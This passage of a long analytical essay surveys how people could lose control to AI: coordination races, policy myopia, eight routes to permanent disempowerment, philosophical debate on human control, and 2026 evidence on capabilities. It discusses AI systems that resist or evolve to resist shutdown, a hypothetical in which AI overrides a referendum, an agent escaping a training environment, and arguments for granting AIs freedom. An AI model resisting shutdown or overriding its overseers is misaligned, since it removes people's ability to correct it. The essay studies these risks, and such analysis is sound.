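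But this holds only if the rival can retaliate. If one year's head start gave a country a permanent lead, breaking the agreement would be worth 5 every year, or 50 in total. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* treats the choice as a game played only once for a similar reason. A player that kept its AI running while the others switched theirs off could outcompete them and switch its own off later.

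Whether people could coordinate depends on how long an early lead would last and whether they could catch cheats in time. One of the paper's authors accepts that coordination might be enough if it requires little sacrifice, but fears that if it requires a lot, people could "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Partial success may not help much, because the race would continue if half of the countries ignored a treaty.

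### A model of neglected dangers

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests a reason why governments might fail to respond in time. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow dangers. Sahoo's model starts after the arrival of AI that can do most human work, and combines three mechanisms:

- Information systems that compete for attention promote whatever is dramatic, so governments spend their time and money on it.
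- Each crisis takes staff and funds from the offices that were working on prevention. Below a certain threshold, rebuilding those offices costs more than any government is willing to pay.
- AI systems go on applying the values that people gave them at the start, even after people's values have changed, and by then few people have the expertise to challenge them.

In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the threshold within 15 to 20 years. If people can formally contest decisions and governments must give some attention to high-impact problems, it takes 25 to 35 years.

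I wouldn't put much weight on these numbers. They depend on how quickly that capacity is assumed to decay, and there is no accepted way to measure the capacity in a real government. All three mechanisms also push in the same direction, which is Jedlička's objection. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Sahoo recommends protected budgets for prevention, required human deliberation on some major decisions even when it is slower, and limits on business money in politics. The last of these would reduce *f* in the earlier formula.

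### Measuring a society's influence

Researchers would need a measure of collective influence to test any of this. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) say that no widely accepted measure exists. Their model covers coalitions and draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions.

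A nine-member committee that decides by majority shows why it makes sense to count coalitions. When all nine members are people, any five of them can settle a question. If AI systems take two of the seats and might vote together against the people, five of the seven people have to agree. With four AI members, all five people have to agree. With five AI members, the people can't get their way even if they are unanimous. A count of human members alone would decline steadily and would not show this change at the fifth AI seat.

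Real societies don't have a fixed number of seats, and people exert much of their influence outside of votes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead starts from each person's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals and combines the results into a total. If most of those goals were private, comfortable people with no political influence could score highly. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes comparing the power of the groups that shape AI. This would help detect a few companies gaining power over everyone else, but not humanity as a whole losing power.

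### What would make the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's course, and they must have no realistic way to regain it. Neither delegating decisions, however many, nor failing to regain control by a particular date is enough to meet the second condition. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why each way of regaining influence would be unavailable.

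An obvious way for people to regain control is to switch the AI systems off. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* assumes that this works technically. The AI systems in its scenarios shut down when the people responsible for them ask, and don't try to prevent it. The essay describes eight ways people could still lose control permanently, and says several would probably operate together.

Society could lose control of AI systems that it is still able to switch off, if switching them off would do too much harm. If software runs the hospitals, the power grid and the food supply, and nobody remembers how to run them by hand, switching it off could kill a great many people. Competition could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A company that stopped its AI to correct it would fall behind companies that never did, until in practice no company used its off switch. People could escape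 this by all stopping together, but they may never be able to coordinate well enough.

In other scenarios, people give up the off switch for AI systems. They might decide that the systems have moral standing and that switching them off is wrong. They might worry that hackers or fellow board members would misuse the switch. They might come to believe that machines should rule, after living in a culture that AI had largely written. A parliament might grant AI systems a right not to be shut down, and protect that right with a clause that later parliaments can't amend. Control might also pass first to a few people, who then keep it or hand it to their machines.

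Finally, the technical assumption could stop being true. Developers might build newer systems that resist shutdown. Even among systems that have no goal of avoiding shutdown, those that happened to interfere with it would survive more often, and later generations might inherit the trait.

These scenarios have no probabilities attached, and some are more final than others. A parliament can usually repeal a law, and people can relearn a skill if records and time remain. Losing control to systems that resist shutdown would be much harder to reverse. By the essay's standard, the loss wouldn't be permanent as long as people could still coordinate and turn the machines off, however long they left them in charge.

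The disruption from switching off AI is one of the few obstacles that a country could test in advance. It could run a region's hospitals or tax offices without AI for a few days, much as hospitals test their backup generators, and see what failed. Such a test would cost money and might inconvenience patients. It also wouldn't show whether the country could withstand going without AI for years while its rivals kept using it.

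## Whether people should keep control if machines choose better

A country that practises running its hospitals without AI is preparing for the software to fail. Suppose the software never fails. AI systems write the laws, set the budget and run the courts, all of it well. Nobody is poor, the prisons are nearly empty, and most people live past a hundred, with friends and projects they care about. The systems ask people what they want and usually provide it. Then 70% of voters back a referendum to give control of the budget back to parliament. The systems explain, correctly, that this would cause about 4,000 extra deaths a year. They continue to set the budget, and nobody can stop them.

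In Bales's terms, this is disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Stories about such societies usually make the choice too easy. Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops* retells E. M. Forster's 1909 novella of the same name, in which people live alone in underground cells while a Machine supplies everything they need. The choice is easy there because the characters have given up sunlight and company, and the Machine eventually breaks down. Neither is true of the people in the referendum. Their situation is closer to the "soft despotism" that the essay takes from Alexis de Tocqueville, in which a strong central system provides safety and comfort while wearing away people's independence.

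Whether such a society would be good matters because some people think it is the best they can expect from very capable AI. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) compares building that AI to boarding a plane. People fly even though planes sometimes crash, because the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash.

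### Control as insurance

The systems could be wrong, and people who keep control can correct them. The mistake might be technical, such as setting up a pension fund that will run out of money in 60 years, or it might be about what is good. If engineers in 1750 had built a machine that perfectly carried out the values of the British parliament, it would have run the slave trade efficiently. Abolition came because people changed their minds and could still change the law.

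Like any insurance, control can cost too much. Let *p* be the chance that the systems have a serious flaw, *r* the chance that people would notice it and put it right, and *D* the loss if nobody did. Let *c* be the cost of keeping control, including the harm people do when they overrule systems that were right. Keeping control then pays if

*p* × *r* × *D* > *c*

Suppose that an uncorrected flaw would destroy everything worth having, and that keeping control means giving up 2% of it. If people have a 50% chance of correcting the flaw, they should keep control if *p* is above 4%. If they have forgotten so much that their chance is only 5%, they should keep control only if *p* is above 40%. The case for control can therefore weaken because people lose their skills, even if the systems become no more reliable.

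If *p* were zero, insurance would be worthless. On this view, the voters in the referendum have lost nothing, because the story is set up so that the systems are right. But the voters can't know that the systems are right, since they have to judge from health statistics that the systems compile and from their own contentment, which the systems may have shaped.

Nobody in 2026 has good reason to put *p* near zero. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The institute has no reliable proof that these methods will work on more powerful systems.

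### Self-rule as a value in itself

Even if the systems were certain to be right, the voters might object that the budget was theirs to decide. John Stuart Mill made this kind of argument about individuals in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought a person with reasonable common sense should plan his own life, and that his way of doing it is best "because it is his own mode". In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill considered rule by a perfectly good despot, someone of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He objected that people with no say in public affairs would stop thinking about them, and that their minds and characters would suffer.

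That objection depends partly on facts, since the citizens of the prosperous country might still argue about philosophy, run orchestras and be as lively as ever. Mill's other point, that a life should be one's own, would still hold, but it is harder to apply to a country than to a person. A woman who chooses where to live controls the outcome, but one voter among 30 million has almost no control to begin with, and so loses very little personal power when the systems ignore the referendum.

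Voters who hand decisions to machines lose something they did together. A choir would lose the same thing if it only played professional recordings, even though the recordings would sound better and no single singer controlled the performance before. The comparison fits government only to the extent that people care about taking part, and many citizens would rather not.

Joseph Raz thought that autonomous people are part authors of their lives, but his view of authority gives the voters only limited support. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would better act on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Most people, for example, do better by trusting a drug regulator than by testing their own medicines. AI systems that chose better would pass this test. But Raz made an exception for matters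 where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. Parts of a budget may fall under this exception, because a choice between longer holidays and larger pensions, unlike the choice of a vaccine dose, is partly about how people want to live.

Some democratic theorists defend self-rule on grounds that don't depend on who chooses better. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund responds to the case for rule by experts with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" That question applies equally to machines. In *Rule Over None* (2014), Niko Kolodny argues that democracy matters because an equal say prevents some people from being the inferiors of others. His argument is less clearly relevant to machines because it concerns hierarchy among people, and citizens might still be equal to one another if a machine treated them all alike.

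Even Cavalli, who thinks nobody is free of outside influence, says democratic institutions need the ideal of self-government. Doctors ask for informed consent, and courts hold people responsible for crimes, as if people were independent agents. Cavalli wants to defend these practices while giving them a more realistic basis.

### A kind master

Unlike the weather, a ruling AI system might have aims and be able to act on them. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions. As in Bales's account, having this power counts as domination even if the agent never uses it.

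Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this theory to AI. Many researchers who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, hope to make it friendly. Sparrow thinks that even if they succeeded, people would be in the position that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described in 1970: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Like a dog that has the run of the house, people would be free only for as long as the AI allowed it.

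Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, so he rejects the reply that a friendly AI's power wouldn't be arbitrary because it would interfere only in people's interests. Following Pettit, he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if people can effectively contest its use, and that their final check on a government is the ability to overthrow it. The systems in the referendum listened to the voters and gave reasons, but they didn't have to give way. On Sparrow's account, the voters lost their freedom before the referendum, when they lost the power to overrule the systems.

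Engineers might instead try to build an AI that could never want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas. He doubts that anyone could impose such a restriction on a superintelligence, and points out that making its aims permanent would also make permanent any error in its idea of what is good for people. He also applies Pettit's eyeball test: whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People living under a superintelligence would have good reason to flatter it, much as dogs work to please their owners.

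Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. Many philosophers conceive of God as perfectly good, more powerful than any AI and impossible to remove. By Sparrow's reasoning, such a God would dominate everyone, so people who value freedom should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck suggests that anyone who rejects this conclusion should stop wanting complete freedom and instead want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while someone can still stop them for the right reasons.

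To support this, Luck imagines that humanity grows decadent on technology it develops with a friendly AI, and becomes so afraid of losing its luxuries that it sets out to attack alien civilisations. An AI that can never act against human interests would not stop humanity from destroying or dominating all other sentient life, but one that can act against them would. The second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates people.

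The example shows that other things can matter more than freedom from domination. But Luck accepts that people in the better future are less free, so Sparrow is still right that they have lost something. Because the example concerns harm to others, it might justify an AI that can block an atrocity, as a constitutional court can strike down a law, but not one that sets the budget against the voters' wishes. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold even limited power over people.

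### Whether the rulers need to be human

EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said people in Silicon Valley increasingly consider or advocate handing control to AI. He thinks this is a "terrible idea".

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* that much of what people fear about AI would be true of any distant future. Past generations had little control over their descendants. A farmer from 1500 might be appalled by how his descendants worship, marry and earn a living, but few of them wish he had been able to prevent it. Hanson considers AI systems descendants too, because people create them and train them on human culture. If people can accept that their great-great-grandchildren will have strange values, he sees little reason to insist on permanent control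 over AI.

The history supports only part of this argument. The farmer had no control over his descendants, but they gained some control over their own lives. In the referendum, the descendants can't change anything. Hanson could reply that the AI systems are descendants as well and that it is now their turn. That reply works better if the systems have experiences or interests, so that getting a turn matters to them, but nobody knows whether they have either.

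Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, proposes sharing control with AI systems. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argues that AI systems would have less reason to fight people if they could own property and make contracts, because they could get much of what they wanted by trading. Freedom would also be good for the systems if they have interests. Barnett has also questioned the common assumption that a future shaped by human values would be much better, in utilitarian terms, than one shaped by AI systems with different values.

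Sharing doesn't have to lead to the situation in the referendum, since people who live alongside AI systems under the same laws could still have a say. But their share of influence could become very small if the systems' wealth grew faster than theirs.

If AI systems have interests, Pettit's theory may also count against human control. People who could erase such a system whenever they liked would dominate it, even if they treated it kindly. Sparrow acknowledges "a profound tension between AI's freedom and our own", but he concludes that people should avoid creating a superintelligence.

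### When wanting control becomes tyranny

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the danger of AI seizing power seriously, but he also worries about what people might justify out of fear of it. One common argument for the danger is that human values are fragile, so an agent with slightly different values might use enormous power to create a future we would find worthless. In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), Carlsmith points out that humans also differ from one another in their values. Two neighbours may get on well today but want very different futures if each could redesign the galaxy. Someone who followed the fragility argument to its conclusion would have a reason to control the neighbours too, and eventually everyone born after them.

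Carlsmith discusses C. S. Lewis's warning, in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), that a generation able to shape its descendants' values would have power over all later ones. But not all influence is tyrannical. Parents who teach their daughter to argue influence her, but she may use the skill against them. She couldn't do that if they drugged her into agreeing with them. Carlsmith looks to the norms that help people with different values live together, such as respecting one another's boundaries, cooperating and sharing power. These norms allow people to defend themselves against an AI that tries to kill or rob them, but not to dictate everything that later generations, or AI systems with interests of their own, may care about.

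The voters in the referendum want to control their own budget again. They aren't trying to decide what anyone will value in 500 years, which would be tyrannical.

### Control by whom, and over whom

"Human control" can mean that some human makes the decisions, that everyone has a share in them, or that people alive now decide for people who live later. The arguments for human control support these three arrangements to very different degrees.

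| Position | Some human decides | Everyone has a share | People now decide for later people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control is insurance | Partly, if that person notices mistakes and wants to fix them | Yes | No, because later people need to correct our mistakes |
| Self-rule has value of its own | No | Yes | No, because later people should rule themselves |
| Even a kind master dominates | No, because a human can be the master | Yes | No, because later people couldn't contest our decisions |
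| Human control has no special worth | No | Perhaps, if AI systems are included | No |

If people keep control as insurance against mistakes, they have reason to share it widely, because different people notice different mistakes. If 1,001 voters judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right 99.9% of the time. That falls to 0.1% if each voter has only a 45% chance. If all the voters take their answer from the same chatbot, the majority will be right no more often than the chatbot is.

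None of the four positions strongly supports a rule that some human must decide, no matter who. A dictator with obedient AI would satisfy that rule, and the people he ruled might well be worse off than under AI systems that chose well. The best argument for the rule is about responsibility. A human judge who sends an innocent man to prison can explain herself, feel remorse and lose her job, and it isn't clear that a machine can do anything equivalent.

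The arguments also count against letting people today decide for later generations, but keeping later generations' choices open may require restricting what they can do. Mill thought nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. A vote to hand power to machines permanently would be worse in one way, since most of the people affected would not yet be born. A constitution could ban such a vote and still let each generation delegate as many decisions as it liked, provided it could take them back.

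### Calls for human control in 2026

Three prominent statements in the autumn of 2026 called for human control, but on different grounds. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) told a group concerned about AI that some decisions must never be delegated, and that decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. He called machines instruments, not persons, and warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed to confront a faceless entity.

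This mainly assumes that a human must answer for such decisions, even if a machine would decide better. Leo also used the insurance argument when he said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences they can't foresee or control. His call for institutions that let people examine and challenge decisions about AI resembles Pettit's condition for freedom. But he could hardly accept Sparrow's argument in full, because Christians believe they live under a power nobody can overthrow. If machines are only instruments, they can't be masters, so the concern is the people who use them.

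Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, argued for human control mainly because of the danger of losing it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could neither fully understand nor be sure of controlling. He called for an international agreement under which AI does what people want and people can "tell when it is going wrong and step in". This is the insurance argument for control. But if AI systems one day proved reliable enough, that argument wouldn't justify his claim that humans must *always* keep control. His statement that elected governments must shape AI's future comes closer to valuing self-rule and giving everyone a share in control.

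Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They described keeping people in control as part of their core belief about AI and as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

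If control mattered only as insurance against AI going wrong, people would have little reason to mind losing it to an AI known to be perfectly aligned. Altman and Brockman's commitment therefore seems to assume that self-rule is valuable in itself, or that being under another's power is domination even when that power is used kindly. Their practical proposals rely more on the insurance argument. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They say that one such precaution, pausing work on OpenAI's most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment, put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

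Altman and Brockman also want society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which suggests that everyone should have a share in control. But Constantin points out that they don't say who would check that companies obeyed the limits, or what would happen to those that didn't. Without an outside check, the companies building superintelligence could decide for everyone else. Altman has warned against leaving the power of advanced AI to a few companies or countries, according to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026).

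## Whether the fears match what AI can do

Burnham, Altman and the Pope all called for human control of AI within about a month. The urgency of their calls depends on three things that people often confuse. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Deployment is how much real work people give it. Authority is whether its decisions stand without anyone's agreement. At the assessor's insurer, capability is whether software can correctly price the damage to a burned kitchen, deployment is whether the insurer uses it for that, and authority is whether anyone may overrule the price.

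A system can have a lot of authority and little capability, or the reverse. Software that closes a ride-hailing driver's account has complete authority over whether he works, even if it only applies a simple rule about low ratings. Much more capable systems often have less authority. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken software pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

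The routes to lost control need very different amounts of capability, and nearly all of them also need people to do something.

| Route | What AI must be able to do | Can it in late 2026? | What people must also do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers control workers more tightly | Assign, time and score tasks | Yes, often with simple software | Install it and act on the scores |
| People defer to AI in their own choices | Rank options, draft messages, sound convincing | Yes | Rely on it without checking |
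| Most people lose their bargaining power | Do nearly all jobs cheaply and reliably, including physical ones | Many office tasks, few physical ones | Replace workers on a large scale |
| A small group rules through obedient machines | Do the work of soldiers, police and officials | Only in part | Put the machines under a few people's command |
| Society gradually loses its say | Run companies, government offices and media | Only in part | Hand over decisions and lose the means to take them back |
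| AI systems seize power | Overcome determined human resistance | No | Nothing, though giving them money or weapons would help |

Employers can already take away control with today's AI, and individuals can already lose it, in the ways the top two rows describe. The argument about what AI can do matters mainly for the other four rows.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

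METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR mostly pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, records how long they take, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. Such a curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

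A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9 months at the latest pace. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months. If that pace holds, AI would complete half of month-long tasks by September 2027 and half of year-long tasks by the autumn of 2028.

These dates are very sensitive to the pace. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave different doubling times depending on the trend's start date.

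| Doubling time | Time until a 167-hour horizon | Time until a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 17 months | 40 months |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 11 months | 27 months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 report) | 9 months | 22 months |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 8 months | 18 months |

An error in the starting point matters less. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

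Doublings may not represent equal gains in ability, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Models passed through the easy stretch some time ago, so it exaggerates progress in the long-run trend more than in the recent one.

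### What a time horizon leaves out

Even if the dates are right, a 2,000-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a year of the assessor's job, and METR warns against reading it that way. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and the professionals who set the human times knew no more about the project than a new hire would. The assessor has learned over fifteen years which local builders pad their quotes, and nobody has written that down for the software.

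A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance at each task. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks of roughly the length at which it succeeds half the time, a little over two hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager has to check everything unless they know which tasks belong to which group.

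Progress has also been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in programming and mathematics and hard when nobody agrees on what counts as correct. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and cautions that the speed-up may not extend to other fields. The latest METR tests included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, but the staff found none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

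Collective control includes decisions such as setting a budget, which is much more like scoring arguments than fixing a program because people disagree about what a good result would be. If AI stays weaker at such work, people have a practical reason to keep doing it themselves. But a government could still hand it over to AI, and the AI's weak judgement would make that worse.

### How agents do in real work

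The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished, without help, tasks that its researchers gave them. The Rundown AI reports that they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

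If the typical task takes about 2.8 hours in the first group and 5.7 hours in the second, a curve like METR's can be used to convert these rates into rough time horizons for OpenAI's work.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon nearly tripled in seven months but is still far below 27 hours. At 80% success, it hardly changed. The figures in the bottom row are shaky because each comes from extending a curve through only two points. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed over the period, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate.

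Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison with data from OpenAI and Google. His figures imply that the agents' horizon at 80% success was about 12 minutes in OpenAI's work and 9 minutes in Google's. Forecasters would infer horizons 33 and 41 times as long from the same models' benchmark scores. Some of the gap may exist because researchers gave the agents tasks that nobody could complete, and Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, may be ahead of both companies. Naam replies to both objections, and only a very large correction would close the gap.

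Agents can be worth using long before they are reliable. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If she checks every attempt and redoes the failures herself, she spends an average of 117 minutes per task instead of 180, and she still decides what counts as finished. If the success rate rises to 95%, the average falls to 29 minutes. Checking takes 20 of those minutes, so the biggest saving left is to stop checking. Companies are therefore likely to deploy agents widely while people still approve the results, and to feel the most pressure to remove that approval once the agents rarely fail.

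AI companies report that people still make the main decisions. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That figure doesn't distinguish changes the AI couldn't make alone from those where Google wanted a person involved. If most were the latter, the figure could fall quickly after a change of policy.

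Deployment is still moving fast. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means doing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, whose staff are among the most sought-after workers in the world, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

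### Physical work

The family with the burned kitchen needs an assessor to price the damage and a fitter to install new cupboards. Once software does the pricing, the assessor gains nothing by refusing to work, but if the fitter refuses, the family still has to wait. No company yet sells a robot that can do his whole job in an ordinary house. Robots in car factories mostly repeat planned movements in buildings designed around them.

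Driverless taxis are the best-known machines that do physical work among the public. Waymo, the leading American operator, gives more than half a million rides a week, and by its own analysis its cars have been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California could still restrict the cars after they were deployed at this scale. In November 2026 it barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

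Current AI falls well short of what it would need to do to end people's bargaining power, as some claim it will. Office workers could still lose theirs while builders, nurses and drivers kept it. Even a kitchen fitter's position might weaken, though, if thousands of former assessors learned the trade, or if an AI on a phone could talk an untrained person through the job.

### AI and employment

Layoffs offer a rough check on whether employers are replacing people with AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is a tiny share of the total, since US employers typically lay off or discharge well over a million people every month. Goldman does think AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts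 of technology. It also estimates that construction work tied to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above trend, more than all the layoffs it counted.

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls shrank by 6,000, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Hiring had stalled, which could be an early sign of automation or unrelated to it.

Company announcements are a poor measure of AI's effects. Some managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting to falling sales. Others may stop replacing people who leave without announcing it. Totals of announced job cuts also leave out workers who accepted worse terms because they thought software could replace them. But if AI had already ended most people's bargaining power, far more of them would be out of work or working for much less. The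 slow fall in labour's share of national income also began long before chatbots.

### Slow adoption or slow forecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, much as electricity did. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. Businesses have a commercial reason to keep that control, because a system nobody can direct is too unreliable to sell.

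Kapoor has seen little reason to change his mind about open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that he welcomed METR's new tests in November and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

Data on businesses give this view some support. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, cite Census Bureau figures showing that 22% of US businesses used AI by August 2026. But among those with at least 250 employees, the share rose from 33% to 42% in about seven months. Unlike electricity, which needed new wiring and buildings, an AI agent can often run on the computers a company already owns. "Using AI" also covers uses ranging from drafting an advertisement to settling every claim.

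Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks most people have underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd calculates that the companies passed that level by July. He had himself guessed that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

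People can also overcorrect. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an upper estimate of about 40. By March this seemed far too low to her, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, much closer to her January forecast. Her March guess may yet be right for the kind of task she had in mind, because METR's latest tasks are harder and its old ones can't measure such long horizons reliably.

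Todd has strong evidence on capability, and the revenue figures show that deployment has also exceeded expectations. But $100 billion in revenue is less than 1% of what US employers alone pay their workers each year. A company can buy a lot of AI and still require a person's approval for decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about this authority, and nothing Todd scored measures it.

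The weak point in their argument is the assumption that businesses will always want to keep control of AI. They have a reason to do so while AI makes costly mistakes, but as the checking example suggests, that reason weakens as mistakes become rare. A business also needs only enough control to serve its own interests, so the insurer can keep firm control of its software while the assessor and the claimants have none.

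### How much power the worst outcomes need

The most extreme fear is that AI systems will take power from people who are trying to keep it. Bales finds that some losses would require much less AI power than others. Systems that were very capable, very numerous and already running important military and economic functions could probably control people if they tried, and Bales counts that ability as domination. But he concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI power, and he considers the case for expecting such power speculative.

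The bar is this high because a system could be richer than any government and still need people to build its power stations, make its chips or keep its bank account open, which would give them something to bargain with. To leave humanity with no influence at all, the system would have to manage without all of those people or be able to force every one of them to cooperate. The ability to finish half of a set of 27-hour software tasks falls far short of that.

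AI could get much closer if it sped up its own development. Bales describes one loop in which AI tools help people build better AI tools and another in which profits pay for more research. There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's progress from the inside. As The Rundown AI summarises it, Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

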